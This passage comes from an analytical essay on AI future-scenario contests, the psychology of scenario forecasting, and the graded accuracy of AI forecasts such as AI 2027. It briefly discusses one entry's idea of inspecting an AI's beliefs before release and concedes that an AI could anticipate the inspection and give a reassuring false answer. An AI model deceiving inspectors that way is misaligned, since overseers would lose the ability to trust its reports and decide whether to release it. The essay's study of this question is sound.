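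Vassar's best guess was that humanity would survive because AGI would come much more slowly. The rules required AGI by 2040, so he could not describe the good future he expected. This supports Czynski's complaint that the contest dictated too much, although Czynski wanted a stranger world rather than a slower one.

Vassar also thought it more than 70 percent likely, and perhaps more than 80, that the society in his story would fall apart well before 2045. He had tried to avoid assumptions less than about 10 percent likely. That rule is reasonable for a single assumption, but a story that needs several such assumptions to hold at once is far less likely than any one of them.

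Mako Yass, the first-prize winner, reviewed his own world line by line in *Appendix to a safe path* (Yass, 2022). He admits that his arrest robots have unnecessary winches that might strangle someone. A more important correction concerns "To Light", in which inspectors learn to read an AI's beliefs and ask what it expects to happen if they release it. If it expects, for instance, that no humans would be left in a thousand years, world leaders are alarmed and agree to cooperate. Yass concedes that an AI that expected the inspection might arrange to give a reassuring answer, and that he doesn't know how to prevent this. But he thinks the method could still work without catching every dangerous AI, because one clear case might be enough to frighten governments into acting.

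Later in the story, delegates spend one relaxed week agreeing on how to combine the wishes of everyone on Earth. Yass wrote that he laughed every time he reread that line. He included it because he didn't want to write a self-fulfilling prophecy of endless conflict and hoped that a prophecy of quick compromise might fulfil itself instead, an idea known as hyperstition. The week is not a realistic estimate of how long such an agreement would take.

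Other omissions were deliberate too. Yass left out some of the grimmest risks because he thought it irresponsible to discuss them in something meant for the public. Vassar wanted to include an American election in which blatant fraud makes a comedian president. He considered this realistic, but a teammate thought it too political.

Wagner described the task as telling the most realistic story possible "under a set of unrealistic constraints". He warned against using his world, or any other entry, as evidence that alignment will work itself out.

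These doubts are good and would have improved the entries. The form had no place for them, so the authors put them in blog posts and interviews. People who read only the entries will be more confident in the imagined worlds than the authors are.

### Required themes and chosen ones

Counting the winners that imagine peace between the great powers would be pointless, since a world with a major war would have broken the rules. Several other common themes also began with the organisers:

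| Theme | What the contest required | What the winners chose |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | No major war, and a balance among the US, the EU and China | A treaty, a shared AI, an alliance of laboratories |
| Safe AGI | At least five years of it without disaster | Inspection, monitoring, quarantine, limits within the AI |
| Longer lives | Figures for the richest and the poorest | A pill against most diseases, and life without a fixed end |
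| Inequality | The change since 2022 | Equal shares in one world, continued inequality in another |
| Institutions | A new and important one | Futarchy, government by lot, online nations |
| Fulfilment | One notable trend | Hobbies, families |

The right-hand column is better evidence of what the entrants think. They could spread AI's abilities among as many systems as they liked, but in "To Light", "Peace Through Prophecy", "Core Central" and "Hall of Mirrors" the strongest AI is in one place or under one authority. They didn't copy this from the organisers' earlier meeting, the Augmented Intelligence Summit. Its *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019) describes a world with many AI systems of varying ability, where people have taken care to avoid creating any single agent far beyond human intellect.

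Judges picked the eight winning worlds, so they aren't a random sample of all the entries. Even if they were, a count of four out of eight would mean the true share could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent.

In three of those four worlds, a scare persuades people to act sensibly. The scare is runaway AIs in "Core Central", a day of false invasions in "Peace Through Prophecy", and a confession in "To Light". No rule required this. The writers may have noticed something true about governments, which often act only after a fright. They may also have read the same things, since people who worry about AI have discussed warning shots for years. The South China Sea incident is the kind of luck that kokotajlod had warned about, since it terrifies everyone and is over in about a day.

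Yass's version is different because people produce the evidence on purpose. Nobody can responsibly arrange a near-war to get governments to act, but a foundation could pay researchers to develop ways of finding out what an AI expects to do. The idea might fail for the reason Yass gives, but people could start working on it without waiting for luck. Yass came up with it while trying to satisfy rules that others had called impossible, and it may be one of the more useful ideas in the winning worlds.

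Better collective decisions are another common hope. Markets guide laws in "Peace Through Prophecy", ordinary citizens govern in "AI for the People", and Core Central analyses legislation. In a winning story from the Foresight Institute's separate challenge about 2045, AI-powered prediction markets spread across Africa. Because the idea won prizes from two organisers, one contest's rules are less likely to explain its success. But prediction markets have long been popular among the sort of people who hear about these contests, so the second prize adds only a little evidence.

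### Four older hopes

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal studied a much larger collection, 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They found four recurring hopes: that intelligent machines will give people much longer lives (immortality), free them from work (ease), keep them entertained and in good company (gratification), and protect them or give them power over others (dominance).

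Each hope has a matching fear. Someone who lives forever may stop being human, and someone who never has to work may become obsolete. People with perfect artificial friends may lose interest in one another, and machines built to give their owners power may turn on them. Cave and Dihal thought that how hopeful or frightening a future looks depends largely on whether humans still seem to be in control.

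Three of the hopes appear clearly in the winning entries. In "To Light", a pill called Brightmoss cures most diseases, and a later process called tempering moves people's minds into something sturdier. In "Peace Through Prophecy", nobody has to work for a living, and many people earn money by hosting parties or entering competitions. "Hall of Mirrors" includes both plentiful gratification and the fear that corresponds to it. Vassar imagined that hundreds of millions of people might be trapped in pornographic worlds, while office workers spend their days on politics and recover with AI therapists.

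Dominance is mostly missing from the entries, unsurprisingly, since the rules require a balance of power, but traces of it remain. The countries in "Crossing Points" have a virtual arena for high-stakes contests because human nature has been slow to change, and the governments in Wagner's story reform themselves to outgrow their rivals.

The hope for wiser collective decisions doesn't fit any of the four headings very well. The contest's questions about national decision-making and new institutions must have encouraged this hope. A novelist has less reason to write about a voting system, so this may be one subject that a questionnaire can bring out and ordinary fiction tends to miss.

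Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, offers another comparison because it was not written under contest rules. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He described what powerful AI could do, if everything went right, in five areas: biology and health, the brain and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He thought AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

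Amodei's vision has much in common with the contest worlds. Both include health, poverty, government and meaning, so these themes are not just products of the questionnaire. They differ most in who holds power. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and use it to set the terms for everyone else. Such a world would have strained the contest's rule that the US, the EU and China stay in balance. It is also close to the hope of dominance, which suggests that this hope is nearly absent from the winning entries more because of the rules than because few people hold it.

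Amodei had a commercial interest in a hopeful picture, and he said less about how people would make AI safe than about what safe AI could do. He was also less sure about work and meaning than about medicine. The contest worlds are weak on work and meaning too. It is fairly easy to write that people will have hobbies, but a paid job like Wagner's party hosting depends on enough people wanting to pay for it.

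### Whose hopes are missing

People who liked the rules were more likely to enter. Wood called them "attractive" in *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), which lists them. Yass said in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on "To Light" that he entered mainly because others had called the task impossible and he saw holes in their argument. People who thought a good 2045 would have no AGI had no way to take part.

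The entrants came from 44 countries, but their occupations may matter more than their nationalities. University researchers wrote "Core Central" and helped to write "Crossing Points", and Vassar used to run an institute that works on the risks of superintelligence. These people were used to writing long documents about the future. Someone with two jobs would have struggled to fill in 23 years of events, even if she had a firm opinion about what AI should do for her.

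The judging probably narrowed the range further. Wagner had noticed that most of the finalists were untroubled by alignment. But "To Light", "Peace Through Prophecy" and "Core Central" clearly reflected careful thought about it, and all three placed first or second. The contest's organiser worries about AI catastrophes, so the judges may have rewarded entrants who shared that worry. If so, anyone who reads only the winners will overestimate how much the entrants as a whole cared about alignment.

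Some people appear in these worlds mainly as a problem. In "To Light", communities that live closer to nature refuse Brightmoss because of rumours that it resembles a flesh-eating fungus. Nobody forces them to take it, but Yass regards each of their deaths as a tragedy, and most of the story after AGI is about the effort to change their minds. A reader who would refuse Brightmoss for religious reasons might not recognise herself in people who believed a false rumour. Yass said that very few people probably lived this way, and that he had never made this clear because he had focused on the conflict.

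A commenter under Yass's appendix was angrier, and called it absurd that a world about living for ever had won when humanity can't support the lifespans it has now. He wanted direct democracy, a universal income and self-sufficient communities. Yass replied that it would not have been honest to make such reforms a particularly important part of history. Yass may be right if AGI arrives on the contest's schedule. But the commenter's hopes were also about 2045, and he could have entered them in the contest only by putting AGI first.

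People's hopes for AI can be modest. In 2026, Anthropic published a study in which an AI interviewer asked roughly 81,000 Claude users what they wanted from the technology. Many wanted to do their jobs better, get help with everyday tasks, or have more time for their families. Few winning worlds offer much to a nurse who likes her work and wants to get home by six. However, the respondents had already chosen to use Claude, so the study is a poor guide to what everyone else wants.

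For *Anticipating impacts* (2024), Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger collected stories from people who would probably never enter a worldbuilding contest. They asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and content producers to write short scenarios about how generative AI could harm the news. They then labelled every harm and remedy in each scenario and grouped similar labels into themes, which let them compare what the three groups expected.

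They asked only about harms, so the lack of hopeful stories isn't evidence of the participants' mood. A second study by the same three researchers, *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), asked 106 people in the US for short stories about the effects of personal chatbots, good or bad, and for an explanation of why these effects mattered to them. The effects people foresaw varied with their backgrounds and attitudes to AI. A contest whose entrants are all one kind of person is therefore likely to miss some hopes altogether, however many entries it receives.

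About a hundred participants are too few to represent a country, and a short story by someone who has never thought about chip factories won't contain a treaty as detailed as the Delhi Accords. The method is more useful for learning what people care about than for working out how to get it. It could also be used to find out which hopes the judges passed over, by coding the contest's losing entries alongside the winners, since all the entrants answered the same questions.

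## Does writing scenarios improve forecasts?

Michael Vassar avoided very unlikely assumptions in "Hall of Mirrors" but still found the story as a whole improbable. A scenario can be improbable even when each of its steps is likely. If it has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as a whole, but few readers notice this while enjoying a story. Critics of scenarios therefore worry that picturing a future in detail makes people too confident in it, even when the author honestly tried to predict. Kokotajlo thinks detail can also reduce confidence, because people who have to write out every step may find plot holes they can't fix. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on the dispute, and a few AI scenarios are now old enough to compare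 with what happened.

### Ten likely steps

The figure of 11 percent is right if the steps are independent, or if each 80 percent is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. But people often estimate the steps one at a time, asking how likely a treaty is and then how likely honest inspections are, and forget that the same conditions favour both.

Suppose the great powers are cooperative in half of all possible futures and hostile in the other half. Each step has a 95 percent chance in a cooperative world and a 65 percent chance in a hostile one, so someone who doesn't know which world they are in gives each step 80 percent. The probability of all ten steps is then 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.65¹⁰, or about 31 percent, nearly three times what it would be if the steps were independent. If the first nine steps have happened, the tenth is about 94 percent likely, because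 the world is almost certainly a cooperative one.

Dependence between steps can also lower the probability of the whole scenario. If early safety rules prevent every accident, a parliament may never be frightened enough to pass the stronger law that comes next in the scenario. In principle, ten steps with an 80 percent chance each could have any joint probability from zero, if at least one always fails, to 80 percent, if they all succeed or fail together. An author who lists ten likely steps therefore hasn't shown that the story is likely unless she also explains how the steps are connected.

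Fallbacks also make a scenario more likely. If ten independent steps each have an 80 percent chance of working, the whole chain has an 11 percent chance. If each step also has a substitute that works half the time when the original fails, the chance for each step rises to 90 percent and the chance for the whole chain rises to 35 percent.

Even an accurate probability for one path is a poor guide to the chance of a good outcome. A commuter who drives through 20 traffic lights, each green half the time, has about a one in a million chance of meeting any particular sequence of reds and greens, but she gets to work almost every day. Similarly, thirty mutually exclusive routes to a good future, each with a 1 percent chance, would add up to a 30 percent chance.

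Improbable details in one hopeful story are a poor reason to give up on a good future, since gloomy stories have improbable details too. A better reason for pessimism would be an unlikely step that nearly every good route shares, such as aligning superintelligence. If every good future required that step and it had a 20 percent chance of success, the probability of a good future would be at most 20 percent, however many routes people imagined.

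Scenario writers deliberately include details that make their scenarios less likely to come true. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thought it was valuable to work through a specific hypothesis even if it is unlikely. He and his co-authors wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

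### Why detail is persuasive

Adding a detail to a story often makes it seem more probable, though it can never make it so. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave the name "conjunction fallacy" to the error of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. They tested students and professionals, including 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of whom analysed the future for a living. Some estimated the chance of an event in 1983, and others the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. The table gives the average (geometric mean) estimates.

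| Who answered | Event in 1983 | Event alone | Added cause | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |

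The forecasters thus rated an invasion and a suspension together more than three times as likely as a suspension with or without an invasion.

The forecasters may have been more sensible than this result suggests. Each saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. A forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland may have learned something from the longer version, in which case 0.14 percent was too low and the scenario improved the forecast, as supporters of scenarios hope. Neither event happened in 1983, but that doesn't show which group's forecast was better, because both groups had thought the events very unlikely.

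However, people also make the mistake when they can see both options. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones and said they would roll it 20 times. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up on successive rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does, so the shorter one is the better bet. But 65 percent of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one, which has more green and looks more like what this die would produce.

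Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but very misleading as the main way to estimate a probability. A plan's success is easy to picture because it is a single chain of likely steps. The plan can also fail in many ways, each unlikely, and people underestimate the combined probability of these failures. Most scenarios in contests about a good future describe plans that succeed.

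Careful wording can keep many people from judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. Only 25 percent did so when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11 percent when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. A contest form could similarly ask how many of 100 possible futures contain a treaty, how many contain honest inspections, and how many contain both.

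Readers of *AI 2027* or a contest entry aren't given a shorter version, with half the events removed, to compare it with. *Burdensome Details*, which applies the experiments to futurists' detailed histories, warns that people who correct themselves when comparing two versions directly have only put a "band-aid" on the problem.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without any new reason to expect it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Students who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter was more likely to win than students who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking some students to also explain the result they had imagined made no further difference. Carroll concluded that events seem more likely when they are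 easier to imagine.

The effect was inconsistent, though. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Fans follow a team's record in numbers, and perhaps imagining an outcome has less influence on a question people already know how to answer.

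### Worst cases that nobody believes

An obvious remedy is to picture things going badly too. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tested this in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, using students with an assignment due in the next three weeks. In the first of five experiments, 81 students each wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario of how they would complete the work. The realistic scenarios were much like the best-case ones, with an average of half a problem each, while the worst-case scenarios had nearly six.

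Students who had written a worst case said that if it came true, they would finish most of a day late. But their predictions of when they would actually finish were about as hopeful as everyone else's. On average, the students expected to finish 1.35 days early and finished almost exactly at the deadline. A fifth were late, though none had expected to be.

In the third experiment, most of the 99 students wrote both a best case and a worst case. One group started with the best case, another started with the worst, and a control group wrote neither. The three groups did not differ significantly in their final predictions or in accuracy. The worst cases were closer to the truth than both the best cases and the students' final predictions, but the students ignored them when predicting.

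In their last experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues found that people take pessimistic scenarios seriously when they predict how long somebody else will take to finish a task. Buehler, Griffin and Ross had similarly found in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. When people predict their own times, they think about their plan instead of how long similar tasks took them in the past.

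A 23-year timeline is very different from an essay due on Friday, and contest entrants don't control most of the events in their timelines. But the writers of a hopeful plan usually want it to work, so they are poor judges of its chances. The AI Futures Project's estimates of Plan A's chances, for example, came from the people who wrote it. It would make sense to ask people who didn't help write the plan.

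### Several scenarios at once

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, found that scenarios can make people less sure of their forecasts, though we would expect overconfidence if imagining a future makes it seem likelier. MBA students made forecasts on business questions of their choice, such as a company's market share or profit margin, and gave a confidence range around each one. They widened their ranges after working with several scenarios.

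The findings are consistent with each other if people judge any future more likely after picturing it in detail. A single scenario then shifts their forecast towards that future, while several contrasting ones shift it in different directions. Suppose a forecaster gives four possible futures 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. After working through all four in detail, she raises them to 50, 40, 35 and 25, with the biggest increases for those she had thought about least. Only one of the four can happen, so the total can't be 150 percent, and she scales the figures down to 33, 27, 23 and 17. The future she thought most likely has fallen from 40 to 33 percent, the least likely has risen from 10 to 17, and her forecast as a whole is less certain than before. Schoemaker attributed the psychological benefit of scenario planning to this kind of effect, in which errors such as the conjunction fallacy counteract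 errors such as overconfidence.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for countries such as Canada. They raised the probabilities of so many different futures that the totals came to well over 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who usually forecast better than their more dogmatic colleagues, were especially prone to this, apparently because they could find something believable in almost any story. Someone who reads twenty finalists' worlds and finds each one fairly convincing may overestimate their probabilities in the same way.

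A wider range isn't necessarily more accurate. Newby-Clark and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and list Schoemaker's among those in which alternative scenarios had no effect on accuracy. One other study in the review found that accuracy improved, and another found that it got worse.

Some studies also found that using several scenarios made people more confident. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, describe a study by Kuhn and Sniezek in which psychology students forecast things like world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Those who used scenarios were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker's study had no control group, and his students probably knew more about the topics they were forecasting. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

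Another possible reason is that people wrote the scenarios themselves in the studies where confidence fell, while researchers supplied them in the studies where it rose. Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed this pattern, but they cite only five studies on the point, so it could be an accident. If it is real, a contest might make its entrants more careful about the future and its readers more certain, which would be a problem for organisers who hope to reach a large audience.

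Phadnis and colleagues wanted evidence from people making real decisions, so they ran workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. They randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. The experts spent the morning evaluating investments in that scenario, then learned in the afternoon how the investments had fared in the others. They changed 55 percent of their judgements during the day at a state transport department and nearly 70 percent at a seaport. But their average confidence hardly changed at the seaport, from 0.811 to 0.814, and showed no clear change at the transport department.

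After the morning session, the experts became more favourable to investments that had proved useful in the scenario they had received and less favourable to those that hadn't. An expert with the same knowledge but a different scenario could have moved the other way, which is a reason for officials to read *AI 2040* alongside other scenarios. By the end of the day, the experts also preferred more flexible investments. This is a sensible response to several possible futures and may be worth having even if nobody's forecasts improve. However, these workshops had no control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice.

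### "What 2026 looks like", now that it is 2026

None of these experiments involved people who spend months on a scenario about a subject they know well. The best evidence about such people is Kokotajlo's record. He wrote "What 2026 looks like" in 2021 for a workshop in the vignettes project of AI Impacts, a research group. Participants wrote concrete stories of how AI might develop and criticised one another's for being implausible. Kokotajlo wrote his one year at a time, adding the continuation that seemed most plausible to him.

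In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and scored them:

| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | **19** |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | **9** |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | **7** |
| **All predictions** | 9 | 10 | 16 | **35** |

The post gives totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. More than half of the predictions were right, which is impressive for an essay published more than a year before ChatGPT. The share that were right fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story depends on the years before it.

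The grader spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. Another judge could easily have reached different totals. For example, the grader counted Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive. But when Collier listed it as a miss in an interview with Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo agreed.

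Some errors were only about timing. *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and that AI matched people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. These dates would lower a forecaster's score, but a government that had used the essay to prepare for a dispute over chips would still have found it useful, even with less time than it expected.

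Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically been wrong about propaganda. He had expected political groups to use AI for persuasion and censorship so widely that liberals and conservatives would end up with separate technology. He had also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. But he underestimated how quickly people would take up chatbots. He had predicted hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026, and he believes there are already billions.

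The outside grader's impression was that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society. Collier's list of hits and misses seems to show a similar pattern. If this holds generally, hopeful scenarios will tend to be less accurate than technical forecasts, because they consist largely of claims about society. An entrant in the 2045 contest who knew how much computing power the biggest model used would have learned little from that about whether countries could agree on a treaty.

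Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and he regards scenarios as a complement to forecasts with dates and probabilities. He values them partly because writing them raises new questions. While writing about 2026, he realised that people would ask chatbots whether they had feelings, that companies would have to decide on an answer, and that customers might not like it. Nobody had asked him to forecast this, and a list of questions about computing power and revenue would have left it out.

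It is harder to tell whether writing a story improved his forecasts. He may be a good forecaster who would have done just as well with a list of predictions. People also chose to grade this essay after it had begun to look right. If twenty people write scenarios and only the most successful one becomes famous, its score shows how well the best of twenty did, which is little help in predicting how well the next author will do.

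### The grading of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors committed to having *AI 2027* graded before anyone knew how accurate it would be. The scenario ends in extinction or a narrow escape, but its early part contains figures that people can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked them in February, after the first year, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They measured the pace of progress relative to the scenario, so a score of 1 would mean that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 that it was half as fast.

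Their overall figure was about 65 percent. It comes from 15 numerical predictions, seven of which were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by topic so that computing power wouldn't dominate the result. A plain average of the 15 would have been 75 percent, and the median 84 percent, so the authors chose the method that made their scenario look worse. These were some of the comparisons:

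| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of the leading company, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

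The software score had started at 72 percent, so it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. The speed-up that AI gave to AI research was also far below the prediction. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said this was mostly because it had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, before the research organisation METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. An error like this can make a forecast wrong even if it extends the trend correctly.

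Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on track, but admitted that some had been easy and that there was a possible counterexample to the claim that extreme chatbot incidents would end. Readers were stricter. One complained about the prediction that developers would update models "frequently", because the word was not defined. Alignment is the part of the scenario that matters most for whether the future is good, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can yet grade the claims about it, because people don't know how to measure whether a model is "aligned".

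The authors used the result to revise their forecast. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of within 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By July, Kokotajlo was telling 80,000 Hours that there was about an even chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. His timeline had shortened again within six months, since this date is earlier and the milestone is harder.

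Testing whether the scenario helped would require forecasts from similar people who hadn't written one. The closest comparison is a survey of forecasters about AI in 2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo mention. The forecasters expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81. *AI 2027*'s forecast was also too high, by slightly more. The forecasters expected AI companies to earn only about half of what they did, while *AI 2027*'s forecast for the leading company was nearly right. The questions and dates differ, and the comparison doesn't clearly favor either method. Beliefs about the long term may matter more than the method does. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores.

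Two scenarios with the same lead author are a very small sample. People have graded other kinds of AI forecast too. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay, but half of its verdicts are still open. The 2045 contest already provides a larger sample. Each complete timeline has at least two events for every year, so 144 of them would contain more than 850 predictions for 2023 to 2025 alone. The entrants weren't trying to describe the most likely future, so many would score badly. It would still be useful to know whether the entrants whose early predictions came true imagined a different sort of 2045 from the others.

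### Probabilities at every stage

One way to combine a story with a forecast is to ask for probabilities at each stage of the story. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a session in which participants wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, and then read one another's work in groups of three. For each stage, they imagined having seen everything up to that point happen, and considered when they would then expect superintelligence, how likely they would think humanity was to lose control, and how likely they would think a good future was.

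The answers show which events a story's happy ending depends on. Suppose a reader gives a good future a 40 percent chance today. She would still say 40 percent after the first two stages, but 75 percent after the third, in which the great powers sign a treaty. The treaty accounts for nearly all of the increase, so the group should spend its time on that.

Her figures also imply a probability for the treaty. Today's 40 percent has to be the average of her forecasts with and without the treaty, weighted by the chance of each. If her forecast without it is 38 percent, then 0.75*p* + 0.38(1 − *p*) = 0.40, so *p*, the probability of the treaty, is about 5 percent. If she had thought the treaty was quite likely, at least one of her numbers is wrong, and she can work out which.

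Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. The organisers of a later version for a student group didn't ask participants to put probabilities on someone else's scenario, and thought the event was better for it. They asked for forecasts on seven AI benchmarks instead, and afterwards felt that three would have been enough.

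Participants' enjoyment isn't evidence that their judgement improved. Organisers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning half of the participants to make the benchmark forecasts before writing and the other half to make them afterwards, then comparing the two groups' accuracy once the outcomes are known. With a few dozen people the result would be rough, but no rougher than the evidence from two scenarios by one author.

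Metaculus's AI Progress Essay Contest rewarded arguments about probability rather than descriptions of a fully imagined world. It received more than 20 entries and awarded prizes to four authors. One winner, steven0461, described a dozen futures in which transformative AI has not arrived by 2050 and estimated how likely each is if it hasn't arrived by then. His estimates were 21 percent that AI needs far more computing power than expected, 16 percent that governments and others agree to prevent or delay it, and 14 percent that a catastrophe happens first. Because he gave numbers, a reader who hopes for a deliberate delay can see that he thought other explanations more likely, and can dispute his estimate.

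Other winners checked forecasts for consistency and accuracy. Hobbhahn found that the Metaculus community expected a slow takeoff when asked about the economy or science, but a fast one when asked directly about transformative AI. AABoyles looked at which advances the community had predicted and which had surprised it. The essays date from the time of DALL·E 2, an early image generator, so their conclusions about AI are old. Both checks would still improve a scenario contest.

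An essay of this kind doesn't describe what it would be like to live in any of the dozen futures. The 2045 contest produced descriptions of life in its worlds but no indication of how likely those worlds were. With its questions about milestones for AI Pathways, the Foresight Institute tried to provide both.

### The odds of a good outcome

Surveys show that many experts are both hopeful and fearful about advanced AI, which someone who has read only the winning contest entries might not realize. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences what they expected from AI that surpasses humans. About 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, while 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance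 to extremely good ones.

As Tversky and Kahneman would have expected, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction varied from 38 to 51 percent, depending on how the organisers phrased the question.

These figures are three years old, most of the researchers invited to take part didn't answer, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting what governments will do with it. The figures are also averages over whatever policies the respondents expected, and Lifland's estimates for the rival plans in *AI 2040* show how much the choice of policy could matter. A contest could ask every entrant to estimate the chance of a good future, both overall and if people took the main decisions in the entry. Readers could then tell whether an entrant who described a good 2045 thought one was likely.

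## Do hopeful scenarios change what people do?

An inaccurate hopeful scenario might still be worth writing if it gets people to work for a better future. Aguirre expected that a society with a goal would start working toward it sooner, and Wagner hoped his world would inspire people to reform their governments. Psychologists have tested smaller versions of this idea, mostly on students and paid online volunteers, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, people who imagined an ideal society became more eager to change the real one, while in others, people who had pleasant fantasies about their own future had less energy afterwards.

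### Describing an ideal society

In *Functions of Utopia* (2018), Fernando, Burden and colleagues asked 201 Americans how much they wanted to help change their society, for example by volunteering, giving money or talking to friends about the need for change. Before answering, three of the four groups described their own ideal society, and the fourth served as a control.

| Average score | Described a utopia | Control group | Difference in standard deviations |
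|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to act for change | 4.76 | 4.34 | 0.34 |
| Satisfaction with society | 2.61 | 3.18 | −0.45 |
| Belief that the present system is fair | 3.15 | 3.75 | −0.50 |
| Appeal of escaping into daydreams | 4.34 | 4.24 | 0.09 (could be chance) |

A difference of 0.34 means that the average person who described a utopia was more willing to act than about 63 percent of the control group. The effect is modest, but it came from only a short writing task.

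The control group wrote nothing, so perhaps writing about any society would have had the same effect. Another experiment, with 197 people, addressed this by having the control groups describe either an ordinary day or the society they lived in. People who described only a utopia, or a utopia and then present society, were again more willing to act. But people who described present society first and the utopia second were no more willing than the control groups. Each group had only about 40 people, so the effect of the order may not replicate.

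Both experiments measured what people said they wanted to do, soon after the writing. As Fernando and colleagues point out, real action takes time, effort or money, unlike ticking a box. Their combined figure for willingness to act is larger, at 0.66, but it includes surveys in which people who already liked thinking about ideal societies also wanted to change their own society. A contest can't change its readers' personalities, so 0.34 is a better guide to the effect it might have.

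### A green city and a city of robots

Participants in those experiments could describe any society they liked, whereas people who read a contest entry get a society someone else imagined. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues came closer to this in *Greens or space invaders*, where they gave people a ready-made city to imagine. One city had clean energy, plenty of wildlife and just enough of everything for nobody to be poor. The other had immense energy sources, and computers and robots that met almost every human need, which makes it much more like the usual AI scenario.

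In the first experiment, with 124 people, participants who imagined either city were no more willing to work for change than those who described an ordinary day. Among those who imagined the green city, though, the people who liked it more were more willing. Liking the robot city made no clear difference. Participants could also donate part of a $1 bonus, and those who liked the green city more were more likely to give to the Sierra Club, an environmental charity.

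The donations are valuable evidence because people gave up real money. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign which city each person liked. Environmentalists presumably liked the green city because they were environmentalists, and might have given to the Sierra Club anyway.

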